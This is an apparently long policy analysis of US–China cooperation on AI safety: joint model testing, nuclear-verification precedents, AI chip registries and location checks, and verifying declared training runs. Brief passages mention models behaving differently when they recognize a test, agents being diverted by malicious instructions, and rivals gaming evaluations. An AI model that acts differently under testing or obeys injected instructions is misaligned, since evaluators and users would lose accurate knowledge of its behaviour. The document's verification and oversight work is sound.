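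Evaluations are riskier because a good tester tries to get the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a trick for improving answers and later became part of how some models work. A tester who shares a new trick like this also shares the ability it unlocks. A precise test of a dangerous skill can also help anyone trying to build that skill measure their progress.

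Bucknall and colleagues therefore suggest that rivals concentrate on less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. But those subjects matter less for preventing catastrophe. A shared test for false statements would not show US officials whether a Chinese model could help someone make a pathogen. The paper ranks kinds of cooperation by risk and leaves their benefits to later research, so it cannot show which kinds are worthwhile. As a compromise, each government could explain who tests models for dangerous biological knowledge, at what stage they test and what result would delay a release, while keeping the test questions secret.

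### The same test in several countries

Friendly governments already test models together. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute lists ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China (UK AISI, 2026).

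In the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download. They examined its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and how often it made claims that a supplied text did not support. In a second exercise, in February 2025, members used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, to test for five kinds of harm. Human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the AI models grading the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, so an American institute that tested only in English could miss a failure that a Chinese tester would find quickly.

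The network published its third exercise, on agents, in July 2025. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other cybersecurity. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the work, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, and put less weight on the models' scores.

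Their caution was justified, because small choices in how a test is run can greatly change the score. Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of breaking into a practice network on each independent attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20 percent. One that allows ten and counts any success will report 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. Both figures are correct, but a minister comparing the two reports might conclude that the second institute had tested a far more dangerous model.

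In July 2026 the network published a guide to automated testing, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which covers how to define a test's purpose and choose suitable tasks. The United States and China could use such a guide as a starting point, but the United States may be becoming less involved in the network's work. It helped lead the first exercise, but UK AISI does not name it among the participants in the third.

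Rival governments would also have to worry about cheating, which is mostly not a problem among the network's members. Either government could train its model on the tasks beforehand or report an inflated score. If both tested a model that anyone can download, each could check the other's result by repeating the test.

### Testing a rival's model

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more but made more errors. Each company learned something that its own usual testing had not shown as clearly. But repeating the exchange was difficult even for two American companies. They nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models in 2026, according to *The US and China Begin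 a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

The United States can test Chinese models more easily than China can test American ones, because most Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average twelve times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. The finding was useful for safety, but the US commerce secretary also presented the report as evidence of American superiority. Chinese developers may hesitate to help a tester whose findings are used to promote their competitors.

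Chinese testers cannot examine the strongest American models in the same way. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the company gave selected organizations access so they could strengthen their defenses. The group grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request to use the model.

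Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Chinese researchers argue they can't assess a system they can't use, while officials in Washington tend to interpret this as a demand for sensitive technology. The researchers have a point, but so do the officials, because anyone testing Mythos for hacking ability would learn how to use it for hacking, and a rival that collected enough of its answers could train its own model to imitate it. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep access to American models off the agenda altogether.

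A locked testing environment might eventually help. The visitor would submit questions and receive only scores, while the model's owner would see neither the questions nor the individual answers. Bucknall and colleagues mention early prototypes that keep test data private. But the visitor would have to trust that the environment was running the right model and reporting the scores accurately, and neither government would rely on equipment that only the other had built.

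### What the nuclear testers did

Seismologists faced a similar problem in detecting underground nuclear explosions. These shake the ground, but so do thousands of earthquakes a year, and no country had enough stations in the right places to tell the two apart reliably. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could pool their recordings. Its members could discuss how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests, but not whether to have one.

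That narrow task helped the group survive. Talks on a complete test ban lapsed in 1980 and relations between Washington and Moscow deteriorated, but the seismologists kept meeting. In 1984 they ran a two-month trial with 37 countries. Stations reported when seismic waves arrived and how strong they were, and centers in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington used the reports to locate their sources. A second trial, in 1991, added full recordings of the ground's motion. Reconciling results from several centers proved too cumbersome, so the group switched to a single center and stations that sent data continuously.

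Formal negotiations on a test ban began in 1994, and the third trial started the following January. By then diplomats could build on a system scientists had been testing and redesigning for years. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provided for 170 seismic stations, along with other sensors. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China signed it but did not ratify it. The network operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

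The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment dealt with a more specific quarrel. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the Senate had not approved it, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Much of the argument was about geology. The rock beneath the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carried seismic waves more efficiently than the rock beneath Nevada, so an explosion of the same size looked bigger from abroad. Seismologists have fitted formulas to the two sites, with yield in kilotons:

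Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield)

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

For a signal of magnitude 6.0, the Nevada formula gives about 370 kilotons, more than twice the limit, while the Semipalatinsk formula gives about 117 kilotons, which is below it. Because the rock differs between the two sites, an analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Semipalatinsk test could have wrongly accused Moscow of cheating.

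The Americans wanted to measure yields on site by burying a cable near the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments on the surface measure how quickly it shortens, which reveals the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred seismology. The two governments agreed to try both methods at a test site in each country. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on September 14.

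Sensitive equipment so close to a bomb might also have picked up clues to its design. The two sides therefore negotiated what the visitors' equipment could record and how the hosts could inspect it. In 1990 they signed a protocol that allowed on-site measurement of large tests, and the 1974 treaty took effect that December.

Unofficial contacts had prepared the way. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismometers near Semipalatinsk, and American scientists arrived that summer. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) want more technical experts in today's unofficial US–China talks on AI. They also propose a role for American national laboratories, including Sandia, where they work.

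The closest AI counterpart to the 1988 experiment would be a joint trial of hardware that checks how chips are being used. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could hide a back door in such a tool and later use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the tool in the open and paying outsiders to find its flaws. Measuring a model's abilities is harder than measuring the fixed yield of an explosion, because a model may do much better with new tools or further training, and it may behave differently if it recognizes a test.

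### Who would do the testing

CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the US Commerce Department. According to Asia Society, it has more expertise in testing advanced models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their models, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI cannot block a release.

CAISI's political position was weak in mid-2026. In April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. The order created a classified process for testing models' hacking ability and encouraged companies to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. American officials could describe the process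 to Chinese counterparts in general terms but could hardly share a classified benchmark.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret environment since 2024. Asia Society thinks weapons-related misuse might be one of the easier subjects for an exchange between the US and China, because neither country wants third parties to acquire such weapons. It considers hacking more delicate because of Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure and American concern about Chinese theft of technology.

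China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself, though several of its members do. One of the strongest is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which in 2025 published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US export blacklist, which would make working with it awkward.

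Authority lies elsewhere, and several ministries compete for it. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires security assessments of the large models behind public AI services. The industry ministry sets technical standards, the police and the state security ministry handle cyber threats, and the planning commission is gaining influence over AI policy. None of them specializes in evaluating the most advanced models. Asia Society says both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", because the people who know how to test models generally cannot decide how to act on the results.

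The dialogue has not yet closed that gap. It began under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and neither Bessent's Treasury nor China's commerce ministry tests advanced models.

The May 2024 meeting in Geneva between American and Chinese officials on AI risks shows why staffing matters, although accounts of it differ. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the conversation drifted toward politics and trade. Asia Society says both sides relied too much on generalists. On either account, the people who run joint tests need counterparts who do the same work.

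### Exchange or negotiation

Writing for the Brookings Institution in July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander argued for a modest technical exchange in which experts would meet regularly to compare how they test for a few dangers, such as hacking, help with weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither government would make its own safety measures conditional on the other's. The two sides would build some trust before discussing red lines or limits on releases.

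They fear that bargaining would ruin the exchange. If the US government used the exchange to press China to stop publishing its models, for example, the Chinese government would see an attempt to hold back Chinese industry. They prefer the example of the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each government announced a restraint it wanted for its own reasons.

Asia Society expects layered arrangements to develop over at least one to two years, with technical channels between expert bodies, political oversight by diplomatic and security officials, and narrow confidence-building measures. These would begin with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. In the most optimistic case, they might extend to loss of control and self-improving AI systems. Asia Society argues that the leaders' endorsement will produce a channel but no lasting process without agencies that can act on what the experts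 find.

Both proposals begin with people who know how to test models, and neither calls for a single arms-control treaty. They differ on whether the exchange should be designed to lead to commitments. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too ambitious for the next phase. In September, the governments went a little further than their Brookings proposal by agreeing to the incident channel, though without red lines.

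Even a modest exchange is politically difficult. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who say that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade skeptics in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to share less.

The Group of Scientific Experts is evidence for the Brookings view, because its scientists, who could not negotiate, kept working through years when negotiators achieved little. But they knew they were preparing for a test ban, so they knew what to build. The Joint Verification Experiment fits Asia Society's view better. Political leaders ordered it to resolve a dispute over a particular treaty, and it helped produce an agreement within two years.

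A sensible first exercise would be for CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory to each build the same downloadable model into an agent and measure how often it stops when told to. This bears directly on loss of control, and the test would reveal little about hacking or weapons. If the two institutes got different scores, they could exchange their settings to find out why, as the seismologists did with data on the rock under Nevada and Kazakhstan.

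## Tracking where AI chips are

Joint tests cover only the models that a government is willing to show. Knowing how many AI chips a rival has and where they are would help a government judge what else the rival might be training. The United States and China have not offered each other that information. But the United States is developing ways to track chips to stop smuggling into China, and some of these methods could serve both countries.

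### Why anyone can count chips

AI chips are easier to count than most things that matter in war because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of those sold outside China. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made more than 90 percent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.

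In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking AI chips from the factory over searching for secret data centers. They estimate that fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, only a small fraction of which hold AI chips, and new training methods increasingly let distant data centers train a model together. A missing chip is hard to find because from a distance it looks like any other computer part.

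Chips can still be diverted even from a narrow supply chain. According to CSIS, the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. A count of chips leaving the factory would have included those chips but listed them under the wrong customer.

### A registry, step by step

A registry is a list of every chip, its owner and its location. Registration would start at the factory, where each chip gets a serial number. Recent AI chips also contain a secret cryptographic key, which a chip can use to sign a message and prove its identity. Each entry should include the chip's model, since one new chip may have as much computing power as several old ones.

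Each sale then adds an entry to the record. Recording every sale is hard, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, but others pass through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors and then many small resellers around the world. Sellers can forge documents and buyers can use shell companies to hide their identities, so Avellar and Grunewald rate paper records alone as a weak check.

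Periodic location checks, done remotely, would show whether chips were still where the registry had them. Inspectors would also visit and look for a random sample of serial numbers. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and inspectors check *n* of them, then

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 percent of the chips a site should hold are missing, checking a random sample of 300 gives about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of detecting that at least one is missing. That chance is nearly the same whether the site should hold 30,000 chips or 300,000. But if only 0.1 percent are missing, it falls to about 26 percent.

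Inspectors also have to make sure the chips they see are real. In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors accused three men affiliated with Super Micro of smuggling servers to China and leaving dummies in their place. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the dummies were non-working copies with serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Switching on each sampled chip and having it sign a new message would expose such dummies. Another option is to tell the owner to send particular chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours, which would be difficult if the chips were in another country.

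Finally, the registry has to account for scrapped chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center found that about 0.45 percent a year needed replacing. At that rate, an owner with a million chips would scrap about 4,500 a year. If those chips still worked, and each ran at 40 percent of 10^15 FLOP per second, they could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in less than a week. An owner should have to hand over a scrapped chip, or destroy it in front of a witness, before the registry removes it.

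### Location checks by signal delay

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate AI chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and that the real signals may not reach inside a data center. IAPS prefers to locate a chip by measuring how long it takes to answer a message.

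A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so

maximum distance = one-way time × 200 km per millisecond

If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a server sends it a question, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way. At 200 km per millisecond, the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server.

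Suppose the server is in Singapore and the registry lists the chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in a Chinese data center, because even Hainan, in China's far south, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, and a round trip would take about 20 milliseconds. The chip might still be in Sumatra rather than Kuala Lumpur. More servers would narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

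Timing a chip's reply to a server can prove that the chip is nearby, but not that it is far away. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that an owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A reply may be slow because the chip is distant, the owner deliberately delayed it, or it took an indirect route. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that traveled about 11,050 km, although the cities are 7,500 km apart.

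A smuggler could also use radio to send replies faster than the assumed speed, since radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond. To be sure of the 1,000 km limit, the server would have to require a reply within 6.7 milliseconds. IAPS expects that chips that haven't been smuggled would often fail this test, perhaps more than half the time, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path.

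Accuracy depends mostly on how close the servers are to the chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* placed one Nvidia chip within 44 km of its declared site and another within 270 km. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best case at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). These estimates can usually identify the country a chip is in, but they can't distinguish neighboring data centers or show who is using the chip over the internet.

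The secret key is a more serious weakness. Anyone who extracted it from a chip in Shenzhen could have a device in Malaysia respond in its place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores recognizing a chip by its physical traits instead of by a key. An attacker who took over the timing servers could also falsify the results.

Location checks are much closer to being useful against smugglers than against the government of China or the United States. IAPS distinguishes companies that are afraid of getting caught from governments that will spend heavily and don't mind discovery, and it puts treaty verification in the second, harder category. Scher and Thiergart suspect that existing chips would not withstand a determined state, and they expect better ones to take at least two years to develop.

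### How many chips smugglers move

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into the country during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that the total smuggled by the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

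Prosecutions offer a rough check on estimates of smuggling. The US Justice Department's March 2026 case involved American servers and other AI technology worth $2.5 billion, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), summarizing an NBC report. If an eight-chip server costs around $300,000, that sum would buy about 8,000 servers, or some 65,000 chips. If the prosecutors' figure is right, the lowest estimates look too low. The total is still little better than a guess, because investigators know only about the smugglers they have caught.

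### What Washington and Nvidia are building

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose location checks based on signal delay, or accept only audits or inventories at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so a buyer might anticipate them and move the evidence. The objection is sound, though the department could fix this in its rules.

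Chipmakers have expressed more doubt in public than in private that tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and others, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Three companies backing the bill, meanwhile, develop location technology and have acknowledged that they would profit, Sputnik notes.

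By early December the bill was close to passing. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported it and related chip bills for the first time on December 3, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. At a hearing on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

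The Commerce Department has also acted on remote use of chips, which location checks miss. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a rule that took effect on November 19 requires overseas data centers to get a US license before supplying Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million points on the department's scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100 chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rule also requires a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which the department considers likely transit points for smuggling.

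Nvidia said on November 30 that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software lets these customers prove the identity and location of their chips to US auditors. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of the millions that existed by 2024 according to Scher and Thiergart. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chip models it would cover or what would happen to a customer that refused. The software relies on signed reports from the chips, which only Nvidia's two newest chip families support.

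### Is it a spying tool?

Chinese officials had objected to such features well before Nvidia's announcement. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Washington for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

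A signal-delay check shows roughly where a chip is and that it is switched on, but not what it is computing. IAPS describes the check as a way for owners to make claims that others can verify, rather than a way to monitor owners without their cooperation. Even so, the results would be useful to a military planner choosing targets.

Chinese officials may worry less about tracking itself than about the remote shutdown it could lead to. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends the bill by arguing that it forbids kill switches, but the passage it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring them. A company could still add one, or a later law could require one. IAPS itself discusses "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip whose location could not be verified. Beijing therefore has reason to distrust a tracking system that only Americans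 control, even if the current software does no more than Nvidia says.

### What a mutual system would need

The Chip Security Act is an export control, so it would track American chips abroad but give China no information about chips in the United States, which has more of them than any other country. The US government would probably not want the same law if it bound both countries equally, since American companies would then have to prove to the Chinese government where their own chips were.

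For tracking to make both countries safer, each would have to declare all its AI chips, run some of the timing servers or at least see the raw results, and examine the chips and software for back doors. The declarations could give a region rather than an address, so that they couldn't be used as a list of targets. Until chips are secure enough for remote checks between governments, inspectors would have to visit. Scher and Thiergart consider such inspections technically possible now but politically difficult.

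If Epoch AI's estimate is about right, a complete Chinese declaration would include hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips. The US government would be tempted to use the serial numbers to find and prosecute the sellers, so Chinese owners would hide the chips. To get a better count, the United States might have to promise not to use the declarations as evidence, which would be hard to defend in Congress.

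Chinese-made chips are an even larger gap in the American system. The research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. Chinese companies supplied about 1.65 million of them, or 41 percent, though a few of those cards may contain silicon made by TSMC. The Chinese share has probably risen since. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200 chips to China under license and has told investors to expect no revenue there, although it sold $2.4 billion worth of less advanced chips in China last quarter. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that Chinese companies make more than half of the AI chips being installed in China and between a third and a half of those already installed.

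China's share of the world's computing power is much smaller. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that the chips Huawei made in 2025 would have about 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's. Huawei supplied roughly half of the Chinese-made cards in IDC's count, so doubling its figure to include other Chinese companies gives about a tenth of Nvidia's output. Beijing might hesitate to confirm the gap, but it would learn the size of the American stock in return. As in Schelling's missile model, knowing the true numbers could let both sides stop building sooner.

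### Finding the chips that already exist

New chips can be registered at the factory, but existing ones are scattered, and no government has kept a central record of them. The most detailed plan for finding them is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the United States and China to halt work toward superintelligence. The treaty would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, public information, intelligence work, electricity monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one country names a site and the other has to let inspectors in. Governments could use the same methods without agreeing to the halt.

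Sales records from chip designers and factories would give a starting total. Owners would then report what they had, and investigators would look for the difference:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips verified as scrapped − chips verified in place

Electricity use would help reveal large sites. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 H100s need around 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. A hidden site with 5,000 would need only 7 megawatts and could be mistaken for an ordinary factory. Finding sites that small would depend more on informers and intelligence agencies.

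Inspecting declared sites is not enough. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on such inspections in Iraq and missed a secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began using a much wider range of information about each country.

Even a good count would miss enough chips to be dangerous. Suppose the two countries together had ten million AI chips and could account for 99 percent of them. The missing 100,000 would be enough for a month-long training run of 10^26 FLOP if one owner had them all and could link them. A registry could make a secret project of that size harder to supply and easier to notice, but it could not rule one out.

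## Declaring data centers and large training runs

A chip registry would show what a rival could train, but not what it is training. To learn that, each government would need the other to announce its large training runs and allow some way of checking. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines such an agreement as a deliberately demanding test case. The United States and China would each declare every training run above a threshold before it began, and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to limit the size of its runs. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers an agreement that only provides warning weaker than one that caps what AI can do, but still useful.

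### What a warning is worth

Satellite images might show Chinese analysts that a huge American data center has started operating, but not whether it is serving millions of chatbot users or training a model meant to break into Chinese networks. Beijing may then prepare for the worst, as each side does in Schelling's missile model, by rushing its own training run, skipping safety tests or planning to sabotage the data center. If Beijing could confirm that no large run was under way, it would have less reason to rush. If it knew a run was about to start, it would at least have time to repair its networks and ask questions.

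How much warning a declaration gives depends on the data center. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 chips about 290 days, if each worked at 40 percent of 10^15 FLOP per second. Declaring it a month before the start would give the other side more than ten months' warning before the model was finished. But the largest site known to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.475 million H100s and could finish the same run in about 20 days. Most of the warning would then come from the notice period, so negotiators would have to bargain as hard over its length as over the threshold.

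Daley's agreement makes sense only if both countries expect AI development to continue without a small, temporary lead becoming a lasting monopoly, and expect to lose more from an emergency response to a surprise than they could gain by concealing a run. Daley assumes this and does not try to prove it. If a few months' lead could decide the contest for good, the country in front would give away its advantage by announcing its plans. The country behind would welcome the warning, but the leader would have little reason to sign. A duty to declare passes the test for mutual risk reduction because it binds both sides equally, but Washington would have to want it while the United States is ahead.

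In Daley's design, national laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A technical secretariat run by both countries would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access when the two did not match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Other countries that host many chips would also have to cooperate, or a company could train abroad.

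According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the threshold can be either a total amount of computation or a processing speed. An agreement like Daley's would probably need both, since a total in FLOP defines which runs to declare, while a speed identifies the data centers capable of such runs. The United States has used a threshold on total computation before, in a 2023 executive order, revoked in 2025, that required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to their own government.

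### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centers did nothing else, and that no secret data centers exist. Daley's agreement makes the second task easy because it has no rules about what a declared model may be able to do. A cheater could still understate a declared run, hide a run inside a declared data center, or build a secret data center. A sensible cheater would choose the method least likely to be caught, so strong checks on two of these methods are worth little if the third is unchecked.

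Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks.

| Layer | What it could expose | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | A run left out of the records or falsely described | The maker or owner has tampered with the chip |
| Devices on network cables | Undeclared work, even on chips that inspectors don't trust | A message hidden in ordinary traffic, or a cable with no device on it |
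| Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters | Extra computation that the owner's software conceals | Disguised work that resembles declared work |
| Whistleblower programs | Secret sites and orders to falsify records | The few people who know stay loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Stories that contradict each other or the records | Well-prepared liars |
| National intelligence | Secret sites, even if the host refuses to cooperate | Evidence that others can't verify |

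Each layer could in principle cover all the tasks if fully developed, but using several is safer because they fail for different reasons. If three layers each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, a cheater would escape all three only one time in eight. But if all three depended on the same compromised chip, a cheater who got past one would also get past the other two.

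### Looking for undeclared sites

The simplest declaration is a list of large data centers, with their owners, power supply and number of chips. The list is useful mainly because it makes any large data center missing from it evidence of cheating.

Large sites are hard to hide because their chips produce so much heat. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes the features an analyst looks for: a very large, flat-roofed hall, cooling towers with wide circular fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A hall surrounded by trucks and loading bays is more likely to be a warehouse. Commercial images sharp enough to show these features cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. In case studies of Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and Memphis, FAS found that companies'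 announcements did not always match what had been built.

Analysts can estimate a site's capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins" by combining such images with building permits and hardware specifications, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. This is easier in countries that publish building permits. Images can't show which chips are inside, who is using them, or the cooling equipment that some sites keep indoors.

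Smaller sites are a bigger gap in detection. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that it can miss data centers below 100 megawatts, and that many of them could add up to a lot of computing. A single 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 H100s, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in around six weeks. Intelligence agencies have better satellites than Epoch AI and can combine the images with electricity records and the count of missing chips, but with a threshold near 10^26 FLOP, they would be looking for fairly ordinary buildings.

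### Checking what declared chips are doing

The basic record in a declared data center is a log of the training run. At intervals, the owner saves a snapshot of the model and notes which data it was trained on. A computer reduces each record to a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. It sends inspectors only the hash, and the owner keeps the record. If inspectors later ask for the record, they can recompute the hash and compare it with the one they received to see whether the owner has changed anything.

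A log like this can be genuine and still leave out a second run. One answer is to have the chips do the logging. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved software, which can then sign its reports with the chip's secret key. Many AI chips already have some version of this, but Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could break the current versions. The two countries would also have to trust chips designed by each other's companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates logging and replaying training as still needing research and development.

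Ordinary chip readings are a weaker substitute. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program taught to recognize training from measurements Nvidia chips already report. The program was right about 98 percent of the time on ordinary work, but caught as little as 43 percent of the best-disguised training. The readings also pass through software the data center's owner controls.

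Devices on the network cables don't rely on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for one on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The device would hash everything that enters or leaves, and rewrite the parts of each message where someone could hide information. A passive splitter on the inspectors' cable would let the data center's owner see exactly what the inspectors receive, which should be only hashes. Neither side would need to trust a processor supplied by the other.

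Inspectors would then challenge a random sample of the records, as they would with the chips in a registry. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, inspectors who checked 3,200 would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. But a device on the outer cables is better at detecting the results of a secret run than the run itself, because training can happen entirely inside the building. Daley points out that if an inspector learns of a run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the news comes too late to be a warning. To provide a warning, the devices would also have to sit on the cables between the chips, where they would be closer to the owner's secrets.

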